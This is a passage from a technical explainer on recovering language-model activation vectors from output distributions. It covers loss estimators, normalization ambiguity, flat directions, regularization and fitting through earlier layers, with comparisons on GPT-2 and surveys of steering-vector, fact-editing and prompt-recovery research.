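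Pettyjohn and colleagues draw tail tokens in proportion to q, which makes every weight equal to the tail mass m_q. The gradient of the estimate then takes a simple form:

∇L̂ = Wᵀp − [Σ_{v in S} q_v w_v + m_q × (average row of the tail draws)]

The term in square brackets estimates Wᵀq. Its only random part is multiplied by the tail mass, so the noise is small when the head holds most of the probability. In the toy example, with A and B in the head and a tail mass of 0.182, 100 tail draws give an error of about 0.02 per coordinate and 10 tail draws give 0.06, compared with 0.17 for 100 draws from the full distribution.

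The paper's test used a synthetic example with 200 tokens. Averaged over 4,000 sets of draws, the estimator's gradient matched the full gradient to within 0.2 percent, while the head-only gradient was off by 63 percent. The estimator is guaranteed to be unbiased for the raw gradient, but clipping the gradient or rescaling it, as Adam does, can reintroduce bias because those operations aren't linear.

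### The comparison on GPT-2

Pettyjohn and colleagues' OmniLens trains a correction for each layer so that the decoded distribution matches the model's final output. Like the tuned lens, it adjusts a matrix and an offset that must work for all texts, so its results are only indirect evidence about fitting a single vector. The following comparison on GPT-2 Small limits each of the less compute-intensive methods to 512 tokens per position. "Early" means the average over layers 0 to 3, and the top-k method uses the head-only loss.

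| Method | Final-layer KL | Early KL | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.043 | 1.019 | 60,800 | 16.3 GB |
| Top 512 | 0.050 | 1.631 | 54,600 | 4.8 GB |
| Top 256 + 256 tail draws | 0.067 | 1.062 | 50,900 | 8.2 GB |
| 512 draws, no exact head | 0.194 | 1.334 | 50,000 | 8.2 GB |

The top-k method does best of the three at the final layer, where the lens starts close to the target. At the early layers, it is 0.6 nats worse than training on the full vocabulary, and adding a sampled tail removes nearly all of that gap. The sampled tail's advantage at the early layers held across three training seeds. The final-layer difference is less certain because, with a budget of 1,024 tokens, the exact-head method ranged from 0.045 to 0.067 across seeds, while the top-k method stayed near 0.046.

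Top-k training also distorted the order of the likely tokens. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared the ranking of the top 100 tokens at early layers with the ranking from a standard tuned lens. The rank correlation was −0.08 for the lens trained on the top 512 tokens, 0.24 for a lens trained with 512 head tokens and 512 tail draws, and 0.34 for a lens of the same size trained on the full vocabulary.

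With pure sampling, the final-layer KL rose from 0.194 to 0.656 and then 1.073 as the budget grew from 512 to 1,024 and 1,536 draws, although more draws should reduce the noise. The training loss rose too. Pettyjohn and colleagues attribute this to instability in their fixed training recipe and don't conclude that larger samples are inherently harmful. For a single vector, the H⁻¹/n formula predicts that error falls as the number of draws grows.

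At this budget, all three methods saved memory but ran slower than the full-vocabulary version. The top-k method was faster only with a smaller set, processing 96,500 tokens per second at k = 256 but 28,900 at k = 1,024. The sampled-tail method needs more memory than top-k because it still computes the softmax total over the whole vocabulary, one block at a time.

Memory is rarely a problem when inverting one distribution, because a single set of logits takes less than a megabyte even for Qwen3-8B. Sampling the target also doesn't reduce most of the computation in each update, which goes into Wg and Wᵀp. So if all of q is available, using it is simpler and more accurate. Sampling the tail makes sense when we store targets for many positions. A good record for later inversion would contain the top k probabilities, the tail mass and some tokens drawn from the tail.

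### Choosing the top-k set afresh

The remaining operation keeps the exact probabilities but changes which tokens the loss includes. At each step we decode the current vector, take its k most probable tokens as S, and compute the head-only loss on that set. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that the set stays constant within a region of vectors and changes suddenly at the boundary, so their theorems about truncated training apply only within each region.

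The loss can jump at the boundary between two regions. At (0.5, 0) in the toy, B and D tie for second place behind A. The loss is zero if S is {A, B}, because those two tokens have the right ratio, but 0.090 nats if S is {A, D}. An arbitrarily small change in g₂ switches between the two sets. The gradient gives only the slope within a region, so an ordinary step can raise the loss, and the vector can zigzag along a boundary. The convexity guarantee also no longer applies.

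Changing the set can nevertheless improve the answer. Take k = 2, start from (0, 0) with a step size of 1, and break ties alphabetically:

1. The set is {A, B}, and the first update moves the vector to (0.12, −0.12).
2. D now ties with A for the highest probability, so the set becomes {A, D}. The next update pushes D down and moves the vector to (0.44, 0.20).
3. A and B are the top two again and remain so. The descent ends at (0.57, 0.07).

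The final KL divergence from the full target is 0.066 nats, compared with 0.218 when the set stayed fixed at {A, B}. It is lower because D entered the loss as soon as its probability became too high.

A zero loss still doesn't identify the right vector. All the vectors (t + 0.5, t) with t above zero have A and B as their top two tokens, in the correct ratio. There are also new false solutions, such as (2, −0.5). This vector makes A and D the top two, again in the correct ratio, so its loss is zero. But it gives B a probability of 0.06 instead of 0.31, and this error is never corrected because B never enters the set.

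Taking the union of the target's top k and the current vector's top k removes that false solution, because B is then always in the set. The vectors (t + 0.5, t) with t above zero remain. This rule requires the target probability of any token that might enter the current vector's top k, so a file containing only the target's top k isn't enough.

The only direct comparison of drift with fixed and changing sets comes from training a network. Khanbayov and Kurban repeated their tail-mass experiment with Llama-3.2-1B as the student, using the union of the student's and teacher's top 10 tokens, rechosen at every step. The student's tail mass ended 0.200 away from the teacher's, compared with 0.327 when the set contained only the teacher's top 10. The gap was smaller with the union in all six pairs of runs.

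Part of that improvement could come from the union's size, which can reach 20 tokens. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because a teacher-chosen set of 16 tokens still gave a drift of 0.279. Judging from the toy, the union may also help because a token that gains too much probability enters the student's top 10, and the loss can then push it down.

Student-chosen sets also did better in a separate exploratory run where students trained on their own text, but only modestly. At positions where the teacher was uncertain, these sets reduced the divergence from the teacher's full distribution from 4.03 to 3.52 nats, which is still far above the full-vocabulary result.

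## Why different vectors decode alike, and how to choose among them

More than one vector can fit the target q, even when q is complete and exact. The final normalization turns many vectors h into the same g, so they decode to identical distributions. Different vectors g decode to different distributions, but the difference can be too small to matter or to measure.

### What the final normalization discards

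RMS normalization divides h by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling h also doubles the root mean square, so g stays the same, and q contains no information about the length of h. Layer normalization first subtracts the mean of the entries, so adding the same constant to every entry also leaves g unchanged. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes both operations as projections. RMS normalization projects h onto a sphere, which removes one dimension. Layer normalization projects h onto the hyperplane of vectors with zero mean and then onto a sphere inside that hyperplane, which removes two.

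Zero is a good guess for the lost mean. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that hidden vectors in GPT-J and Pythia have a mean close to zero even before layer normalization subtracts it. The same is true of Llama-3 8B, which uses RMS normalization and never subtracts the mean. The length has no similar default value, so the best available guess is the typical length of real activation vectors at that layer.

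The small constant ε in the divisor, which Finlayson and colleagues write as √(ε + mean of the squared entries), makes g depend very slightly on the length of h. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and entries of h whose root mean square is 1, doubling h lengthens g by about four parts in a million, which rounding error would usually hide.

A learned gain close to zero nearly erases a single coordinate of h in the same way. Xu (2026) found a few such coordinates in two Qwen3 models (*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*). We recover h from g by dividing by the gains, so a tiny gain magnifies any error in g.

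### Descending on h

Under RMS normalization, ignoring ε, L(ch) = L(h) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

h·∇L(h) = 0

The gradient is perpendicular to h. By Pythagoras' theorem, a plain step of size η then gives

‖h − η∇L‖² = ‖h‖² + η²‖∇L‖²

so h gets longer with every step until the gradient reaches zero. The gradient also shrinks in proportion as h grows, because ∇L(ch) = ∇L(h)/c. *AdamP* (2020) derives both facts for network weights that a normalization layer follows. Together they mean that a longer vector turns more slowly. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), multiplying the starting length by C has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by C².

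Suppose the toy example had a normalization step that rescaled every vector to the length of (1, 0.5), and the target distribution came from that vector. Starting from h = (1, 0), the gradient is (0, −0.218), and a step of size 1 turns h by 12 degrees. Starting from (10, 0), which decodes to the same distribution as (1, 0), the same step size turns h by only 0.12 degrees.

With momentum or Adam, the update isn't just the current gradient. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) points out that it then need not be perpendicular to the vector, so the length can shrink as well as grow. Rescaling h to a fixed length after each step undoes either change without affecting the decoded distribution.

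Descending on h also loses the guarantee of a single minimum. Suppose the target comes from (3, 3), which splits nearly all the probability between A and B, and normalization puts every vector on the circle through that point. The loss then has a second minimum at (−3, −3), where C and D get nearly all the probability and the KL divergence is 5.97 nats. Gradient descent with small steps ends there if it starts within 20 degrees of that direction. Descending on g and then converting the result to h avoids this.

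### Nearly flat directions

Khanbayov and Kurban checked that the unembedding matrices of all seven of their models have full column rank, so W maps no direction of g to zero. Two different vectors g can still decode to almost the same distribution. To see how close they are, let g decode to p and let g + δ decode to p′. From the definition of softmax,

KL(p‖p′) = logsumexp(W(g + δ)) − logsumexp(Wg) − p·Wδ

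For small δ, the first logsumexp is approximately logsumexp(Wg) + p·Wδ + ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss at g. The first two terms cancel, leaving

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Since H is the covariance of the rows of W under p, this is half the variance of the logit changes w_v·δ, with each token weighted by its probability. Moving the vector a distance s in a direction with curvature λ produces an error of λs²/2 nats. If we tolerate an error of τ nats, the vector can be off by up to √(2τ/λ) in that direction.

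In the toy, the curvature depends on how confident the prediction is. At each of these three vectors, it is the same along both axes:

| g | Probability of A | Curvature | Cost of a 0.3 move, in nats | Move that costs 0.001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.06 |
| (3, 0) | 0.907 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| (6, 0) | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.64 |

The loss becomes flat in every direction as the top token's probability, p_top, approaches 1. The variance of the scores is at most their mean squared distance from the top token's score, so the curvature in any direction is at most (1 − p_top)D², where D is the largest distance between two rows. If p_top is 0.999, that limit is D²/1000. The log-ratios used in the linear method don't flatten in this way.

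The other source of flatness is W itself. A singular value decomposition of W gives d perpendicular directions, each with a singular value, which is the factor by which W stretches a move in that direction when turning it into logit changes. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small's singular values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, reports that LLaMA-2 13B has one singular value much larger than the rest, and that the others decline noticeably only at the very end. Cancedda calls the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", which is 256 of 5,120 directions in this model.

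A small singular value doesn't guarantee a flat loss, though, because it weights all tokens equally, while the KL divergence depends mainly on the probable ones. In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu took the final hidden vector for each of 1,024 documents and replaced its component in the weakest 5 percent of directions with an average value. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted distribution several times as much on average (3.5 and 4.1 times for the two Qwen3 models). They changed which token was most probable in 25 to 48 percent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

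Xu's explanation is that these directions contain a large part of the difference between the rows of the two leading candidates. Raising the softmax temperature, which spreads the probability over more tokens, reversed the result. At a temperature of 8, changes in the weak directions had only 9 to 30 percent of the effect of random ones. Documents also varied a lot around the average, and the effect on the prediction was larger than random in only 47 to 68 percent of them.

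This matters for the linear method, where people often discard the system's smallest singular values to limit rounding errors. Xu tried a similar cut on W itself. Removing the weakest 20 percent of directions raised the next-token loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random directions did. To find which directions are flat for a particular target, we should use H rather than the singular values of W, because H takes the probabilities into account.

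### Whether the model uses weakly read directions

Errors in weakly read directions can do harm because models use those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found one use in what they call entropy neurons, last-layer units with large output weights that point almost entirely into GPT-2's near-null directions. These neurons hardly affect the logits directly, but they make h longer, and the normalization then shrinks its other components.

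A direction that is flat for g is not always flat for h. If the toy example has a third coordinate that W ignores and a normalization to length 1.118, the vector (1, 0.5, 0) still gives A a probability of 0.509. Changing the third coordinate to 1.118 makes h longer, so the normalization shrinks the first two coordinates to (0.707, 0.354), and A's probability falls to 0.436. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities become more even.

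Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average, once with the normalization's divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but removed much of the six entropy neurons' effect. According to Xu's account of their results, about 80 percent of such neurons' effect goes through the divisor in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, and about 40 percent in Pythia.

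At earlier layers, Cancedda found a different use for the dark component. An attention head, the component that copies information between positions, must distribute a fixed total of attention even when there is nothing useful to copy. Much of the surplus goes to the first token, the "attention sink". In LLaMA-2 13B, the vector at that position is very long and almost entirely dark from layer 3 until near the end of the network. Removing the dark component raised the loss sharply. When Cancedda kept it and removed the next-weakest quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Swapping dark components between texts, which leaves the first position unchanged, didn't raise the loss as sharply, so Cancedda concluded that they mainly support the sink.

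Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They also left the first position alone and exchanged dark components elsewhere, but they tested whether the model could still use its context. In one test, the input was a string of 64 random tokens, given twice. Exchanging dark components across four layers at a time in Qwen3-8B cut copying accuracy nearly to zero at many depths. As a control, they exchanged components in other directions, which did equal damage on ordinary text but left copying largely intact.

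A second test used passages that contradict well-known facts. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88 percent of cases. This fell to 22 percent when the researchers shuffled dark components between positions in layers 20 to 23, compared with 81 percent for the control. The model's accuracy on questions about cities, asked without a passage, barely changed. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, and its rate on the passage test fell from 83 to 65 percent.

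The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Cancedda measured average loss on ordinary text, and that loss also stayed close to normal at most depths in Kuleshova and colleagues' experiments. A reconstructed vector with the wrong dark component could therefore decode correctly and leave the average loss almost unchanged, yet prevent the model from using its context.

### When close distributions imply close vectors

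In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about whole models. The KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small even though no linear map relates their internal vectors. In their construction, both models favour the same token for every input, but their unembedding rows are arranged differently. Making all the rows longer makes both models more confident, so the remaining tokens get less probability and the models' disagreement about them adds very little to the KL divergence.

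In a simulation, increasing the row length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are related linearly, stayed at or below 0.001. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance based on the variance of log-probability differences and proved that closeness by this measure does guarantee similar vectors. But the bound was too loose to give a useful guarantee for the image classifiers they trained.

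In their later paper, Nielsen and colleagues replace this distance with the distance between logits, which they divide by the smallest singular value of the matrices of row differences to get their bound. The same reasoning applies to a single vector. If Δ is the matrix of row differences from the linear method, an error of size e in the log-ratios produces an error in g of at most e divided by Δ's smallest singular value.

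They also compared ways of training a student to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the student's canonical correlation with its teacher was 0.52 when trained on KL divergence and 0.76 when trained on squared logit error. The two students' accuracies were nearly the same, at 48 and 49 percent. In an inversion W is fixed, so its rows can't be rearranged and the worst cases in these papers can't occur. Confident predictions still flatten the KL divergence, however.

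### Choosing one vector

When the target doesn't determine the vector's component along some direction, the starting point determines it by default, because plain gradient descent hardly moves the vector along a flat direction. With a step size of 1 and a curvature of 10⁻⁶, 99.9 percent of the initial error remains after 1,000 steps. Starting from zero therefore assumes that the original vector had almost no component in the flat directions, and starting from the mean of real activations assumes that it had an average one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* starts each search from the embedding of a random real token and reports that this consistently reduces the number of steps. The equivalent here would be to start from an activation recorded at the same layer.

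Adding a length penalty, (α/2)‖g‖², to the loss makes the choice explicit. Near the minimum, the penalty keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the component along each direction, where λ is the curvature in that direction. With α = 0.001, that is 99.8 percent where the curvature is 0.47 and 0.1 percent where it is 10⁻⁶. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that real vectors are centred on zero and vary equally in all directions. Xu's measurements contradict the assumption of equal variation for vectors in the last few layers, where the weakest 5 percent of directions hold 1.5 to 6.6 times their share of the variance. So the penalty could suppress components in which real vectors vary more than average. A length penalty on h doesn't help choose among vectors, because it can shrink h towards zero without changing the decoded distribution.

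We can replace these assumptions with measurements. Record many activations at the same layer, compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and add the penalty

(α/2)(g − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(g − μ)

The expression multiplied by α/2 is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far g is from the mean relative to how much real vectors vary in that direction. It also uses correlations between coordinates. Suppose the toy has a third coordinate that doesn't affect the logits. In recorded vectors, all three coordinates have a mean of zero, and the third averages twice the first, whatever the second is. For the target produced by (1, 0.5), a weak length penalty sets the third coordinate to 0, while a weak covariance penalty sets it to about 2.

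*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this distance, after reducing the number of dimensions, to limit how far an edit can move an activation. It assumes that real activations form a single ellipsoidal cloud. Estimating an invertible Σ takes more than d recordings, and it would be sensible to exclude first-token vectors because they are so unlike the others.

A more flexible option is to train a generative model on real activations, which avoids assuming a particular shape for the cloud but requires training another network. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model this way and uses it to keep edited activations realistic. That model treats each token position separately, so it can't use the surrounding text to choose among vectors that decode alike.

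Finally, we could search a collection of recorded activations for the one whose decoded distribution is closest to q. The result is a vector the model can produce, but its distribution will rarely match q exactly, and the match may be poor if q is unusual. Starting gradient descent from this vector improves the match while keeping the vector's components in the flattest directions.

If we only want to produce q at the last layer, any of these methods will work, provided the penalty is weak enough not to harm the fit. A weak covariance penalty seems the best first choice for recovering the original vector, because it uses information about real activations that q doesn't contain.

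### Testing a reconstruction

A quick test is to run the descent from many starting points and compare the resulting vectors. In the toy example, with the target distribution taken from (6, 0), runs starting at (6, 0.5) and (6, −0.5) both come within about 0.0002 nats of the target after 100 steps of size 1, but their vectors are still 0.6 apart. The starting points should differ as widely as real activations do, or the test will underestimate how much the vectors can vary. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the result is accurate, because with a length penalty on g, every run converges to the same vector even if the penalty has removed a large part of the original.

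The eigenvalues of H give the same information without repeated runs. For each eigenvalue λ, we can compare the permitted error √(2τ/λ) with the standard deviation of real activations along that eigenvector. If the permitted error is larger, the target barely constrains that component. The formula is only reliable for small moves, so a few of the flattest directions are worth checking by moving the vector along them and decoding it again.

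Both tests measure ambiguity, not error. To measure error, we can decode real activations, reconstruct a vector from each distribution and compare it with the original. For h, we should compare only the directions, because the length is lost. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as the distance from the original to the mean activation, since real vectors may all be fairly similar. Xu's results suggest reporting the error separately for strongly and weakly read directions, because a single overall distance can hide a small error that changes the prediction.

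When the original is unknown, we can still check whether the reconstruction looks like a real activation. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) scores a hidden state by its average distance to the nearest recorded states, and sets a cutoff that only a small, chosen fraction of normal states would exceed. A reconstruction that exceeds the cutoff is probably unrealistic, but one that passes could still differ from the original.

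The most demanding test is to replace the original vector with the reconstruction in the model and compare what the model does next. For a vector from the last layer, this adds no new information, because only the readout uses that vector. At an earlier layer, later layers and later positions also use the vector, including components that the readout barely uses. Kuleshova and colleagues' experiments suggest measuring copying and the use of context as well as average loss. They also suggest testing a control vector with an error of similar size in other directions, to show whether any damage comes from the particular components that the reconstruction got wrong.

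## Fitting a vector at an earlier layer or at the input

When the unknown vector is at an earlier layer or at the input, the remaining layers transform it before the readout decodes it. Gradient descent can fit the vector through those layers, but it may fail to reach the target or may find one of many vectors that match it.

### Descent through the remaining layers

1. Freeze the model's weights, so that the trial vector x is the only thing that can change.
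2. Run the model on a text up to the chosen layer, and put x in place of the activation vector at the chosen position.
3. Run the remaining layers and the readout to get the decoded distribution p.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between the target q and p.
5. Backpropagate, which means applying the chain rule one layer at a time from the loss back to x.
6. Move x a short distance against the gradient and return to step 3.

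To fit the input instead, we optimize the input embeddings (the vectors that replace the tokens before the first layer) and run the whole network at each step.

If K is the Jacobian of g with respect to x, the chain rule gives

∇L = KᵀWᵀ(p − q)

The gradient with respect to x is the readout gradient, Wᵀ(p − q), carried back through the layers by Kᵀ. K depends on x and also on the rest of the text, because attention mixes in vectors from other positions. A vector fitted in one text can therefore decode to a different distribution in another.

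Each step takes more computation than fitting through the readout alone. For Qwen3-8B, running all the layers forwards and backwards at one position takes roughly 30 billion operations, about 12 times as many as the readout. If the vector is at an earlier position, each step must also recompute the later positions. In *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, one step for a batch of 64 inputs to a model with a billion parameters initially took about 11 seconds on a laptop. Freezing the weights, which avoids computing gradients for them, saved more time than any of the author's other changes.

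### Why convexity is lost

Suppose the toy model has one layer before its readout, which adds x₁² to the first coordinate:

g = (x₁ + x₁², x₂)

The target produced by g = (1, 0.5) requires x₁ + x₁² = 1, so (0.618, 0.5) and (−1.618, 0.5) both decode to exactly that target. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the first from (0, 0) and the second from (−1, 0), although both starting points give every token a probability of 0.25.

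Halfway between the solutions, at (−0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is 0.337 nats. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex loss can't be higher between two minima than it is at both of them. The layer's derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 + 2x₁, which is zero at this point, so the gradient doesn't move x₁ in either direction.

The Hessian shows where the guarantee fails. If H is the Hessian with respect to g, the Hessian with respect to x is

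KᵀHK + Σ_i [Wᵀ(p − q)]_i ∇²g_i

The first term can't be negative in any direction, because H is a covariance matrix. The second term comes from the curvature of the layers and can have either sign. At (−0.5, 0.5) in the toy example, the curvature along x₁ is 0 from the first term and −1.11 from the second. The second term disappears when p equals q, so the loss is bowl-shaped, or at worst flat, immediately around each exact solution, and the difficulty is in reaching that region.

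A layer can also make some target distributions impossible to match. In the toy example, g₁ is never below −0.25, so no x can match the distribution produced by g = (−1, 0.5). Real layers may be less restrictive. Nikolaou and colleagues cite Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), who show that the building blocks of modern architectures are almost always surjective, meaning every possible output has an input that produces it.

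### A linear shortcut through the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the remaining layers with one fixed matrix J, giving the next-token distribution softmax(W norm(Jh)). The logits are therefore linear in h except for the normalization.

We can move part of the normalization into W. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does this with its linear part, the learned gains, so each token's row absorbs them. What remains is division by the root mean square of Jh. If we leave out this division and let W include the gains, we get

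p = softmax(WJh)

This is the original problem with WJ in place of W. The gradient is JᵀWᵀ(p − q), the Hessian is JᵀHJ, and the loss is convex again. The linear method also works, using the rows of WJ, which Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens vectors.

Leaving out the division does no harm when the target came from the lens itself. The vector that W originally acted on had a root mean square of 1 because normalization had rescaled it. An exact fit finds an h for which Jh equals that vector, so normalizing Jh leaves it unchanged. For a hand-written target, the root mean square of the fitted Jh will usually be some other number r, and the full lens will divide all the logits by r. If r is 2, the logits are halved and the distribution becomes flatter than intended.

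The matrix J can add further ambiguity. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, adding n to h doesn't change Jh. Suppose J in the toy sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, 0.5h₁). The target from (1, 0.5) then requires h₁ = 1 but allows any h₂. This J also shrinks the set of reachable targets, since g₂ must be half of g₁.

A direction that J shrinks but doesn't eliminate is nearly as much of a problem, because a singular value σ multiplies the curvature by σ². If J instead multiplies the second coordinate by 0.1, the solution is (1, 5), and the curvature along h₂ falls from 0.384 to 0.00384. A descent step of size 1 removes only 0.4 percent of the error in that coordinate.

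J favours directions with consistent effects, so a direction that J shrinks may still matter to the model. It can have a large effect in every text and still nearly vanish from J if the effects point in different ways and cancel in the average. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that J's singular values don't determine how much real activations vary along its directions, so we can't assume that the missing components are small.

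Even if the real layers decode the fitted vector differently, it could be a good starting point for descent through the full network.

### Moving the input embeddings

*Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* describes a direct test of fitting input embeddings to a target distribution by gradient descent. The first experiments used ModernBERT-large, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in blanks. The author computed the model's distribution for "The animal that says neigh is a ____", then adjusted the input embeddings of "The animal that says bark is a ____" until they gave the same distribution.

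The initial gradients were hard to interpret. The author looked for the vocabulary token whose embedding was closest to them in direction, hoping for something like "neigh", but no token clearly stood out. The gradients were also almost perpendicular to the embeddings they would change, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01.

Adam nevertheless matched the distribution quickly. The embedding of "bark" moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, although the cosine similarity between its path and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3. It moved about 0.8 units in 500 steps, while the two words are about 2.5 units apart. Even after 10,000 steps, the optimized vector was still nearest to "bark". A vector has to move at least half the distance to another token before it can be nearest to that token, so "neigh" was never close to becoming the nearest.

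Over 64 examples, the KL divergence approached zero while the distance the embeddings moved levelled off. The "bark" example was unusual in moving towards a sensible word. The author then replaced the starting embeddings with random points from an ellipsoid fitted to the model's vocabulary. Gradient descent converged again, and again no embedding moved far enough to change its nearest token.

The follow-up used Llama-3.2-1B, which predicts the next token. The author built 64 "sentences" of random embeddings and fitted them all to the distribution that follows "The animal that says 'neigh' is a". The average KL divergence fell below 0.01 nats in under 1,000 steps. Nearly all coordinates moved by less than 0.02, and the embeddings' total movements were small compared with the distances between random pairs of tokens. This time the nearest tokens changed, but the new ones made no sense. The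 Llama code also penalized the size of the embeddings, so fitting the distribution wasn't the only cause of the movement.

### Are solutions close to every starting point?

From these results, the author concludes that good solutions are "close to everywhere" and form a vast, connected set that descent can reach from any starting point. Counting equations and unknowns supports part of this conclusion. To reproduce a distribution exactly, the network must produce the right g, which imposes at most d equations. Ten free input embeddings in Llama-3.2-1B, where d is 2,048, provide 20,480 unknowns. Unless the equations conflict, exact solutions should form a set with more than 18,000 dimensions, and a set that large can easily pass near most starting points.

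A single activation vector has d unknowns and about d equations, so the same argument doesn't apply. We should expect isolated solutions, or a curve of them if the final normalization discards one number. The toy example with its extra layer has exactly two solutions. In practice, the readout barely changes along some directions, so some equations constrain the vector only weakly. This adds approximate solutions but no exact ones.

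The conclusion also goes beyond what the experiments tested. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats is a close but not exact match. Since the Llama average was below 0.01 across 64 runs, no run can have ended above 0.64 nats, but a few could have ended well above the average. The Llama runs used only one target, which the model was known to be able to produce, and all the random starting points came from the region where real embeddings lie. None of the measurements show whether the solutions are connected.

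The prompt searches by Wang, Zhu and Shi suggest that other targets may be harder. A stronger test would use a range of targets, start far from the vocabulary embeddings and optimize only one embedding at a time.

### Fitting one vector to a chosen answer

Researchers had already been fitting single vectors inside a network, usually to make it give a particular answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early example, a method for editing facts called ROME. To make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME fits a vector z to replace the output of one middle layer's feed-forward block at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". The block's output is one of the terms that the layer adds to the activation vector.

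The loss has two parts:

- the average of −log P("Rome") over several copies of the prompt, each with different random text in front
- the KL divergence between the edited and original models' next-token distributions after "Eiffel Tower is a".

The first part is a cross-entropy whose target distribution puts all its probability on one token. This target constrains the vector very little, so many vectors would make "Rome" likely while damaging the model's other predictions about the tower. The KL penalty rules out many of these by penalizing changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the tower is. The random text makes the vector work in more than one context. ROME then changes the layer's weights so that the block outputs z whenever the model processes text about the tower.

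A successful edit doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact in that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard method for locating a fact did not help predict which layer would be best to edit. This is less surprising if we think of editing as an inversion. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of coordinates to meet only a few requirements, so it can find a working vector at many layers.

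A steering vector is a fixed vector v that is added to activations rather than replacing them, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Most steering vectors are differences between average activations on two sets of prompts, but gradient descent can also produce one from very little data. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) optimizes a vector on a single example for a model that reads both images and text. The method picks an example near the boundary of the model's knowledge, where its answers vary, and adds the resulting vector to the activations of all the image tokens. The optimization targets better behaviour on a task, not a full distribution or a recorded activation, and the vector also improved results on inputs not used in the optimization.

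More than one vector may transfer to new inputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply the null-space argument to the real network. To first order, adding αv changes the logits by α times the Jacobian applied to v, so the output stays the same if we add to v any vector that the Jacobian maps to zero. Their proof assumes that such vectors exist. They argue that large models often have Jacobians of low effective rank, but this only implies that some directions have very small effects, not that any have zero effect.

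Their experiments are weaker evidence than the argument. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, and measured the trait in the generated text. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 on Qwen2.5-3B, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. When they tested 50 directions for each trait, the average exceeded the threshold for sentiment on both models and for politeness on Llama. But a random perpendicular direction isn't a null direction, and a vector of length 1 may be too short to have much effect. A stronger test would scale the added vector to the length of the steering vector and compare whole output distributions.

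They also compared steering vectors built by two methods. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the traits differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The effects could be similar because neither vector changed the traits much, so this result doesn't by itself show that such dissimilar vectors can steer a model equally well.

### Requiring real tokens

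We can remove most of the ambiguity by accepting only inputs made of real tokens. There are infinitely many lists of ten embeddings but only finitely many ten-token prompts, and two different prompts almost never produce the same internal vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, no two prompts up to the maximum length give the same activation vector at the last token. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with smooth components and random initial weights, after any finite number of gradient descent steps of size less than 1.

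The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. For components this smooth, the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors, then shows that training can't move the weights into that set. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate exceptions, such as giving two tokens identical embeddings or rounding the weights to a few bits.

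It also doesn't show how far apart the vectors are, so the researchers measured this. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions among the about 5 billion pairs formed from 100,000 prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

#### From a distribution to a prompt

The theorem concerns activation vectors, but different vectors g also give different distributions, so the full next-token distribution should usually identify a short prompt as well. Skapars and colleagues tested this with SODA, using all the logits for a single next token as the target. On TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, it recovered 79.5 percent of random inputs of 1 to 10 tokens exactly. The rate depended heavily on length:

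| Input length in tokens | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 XL | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
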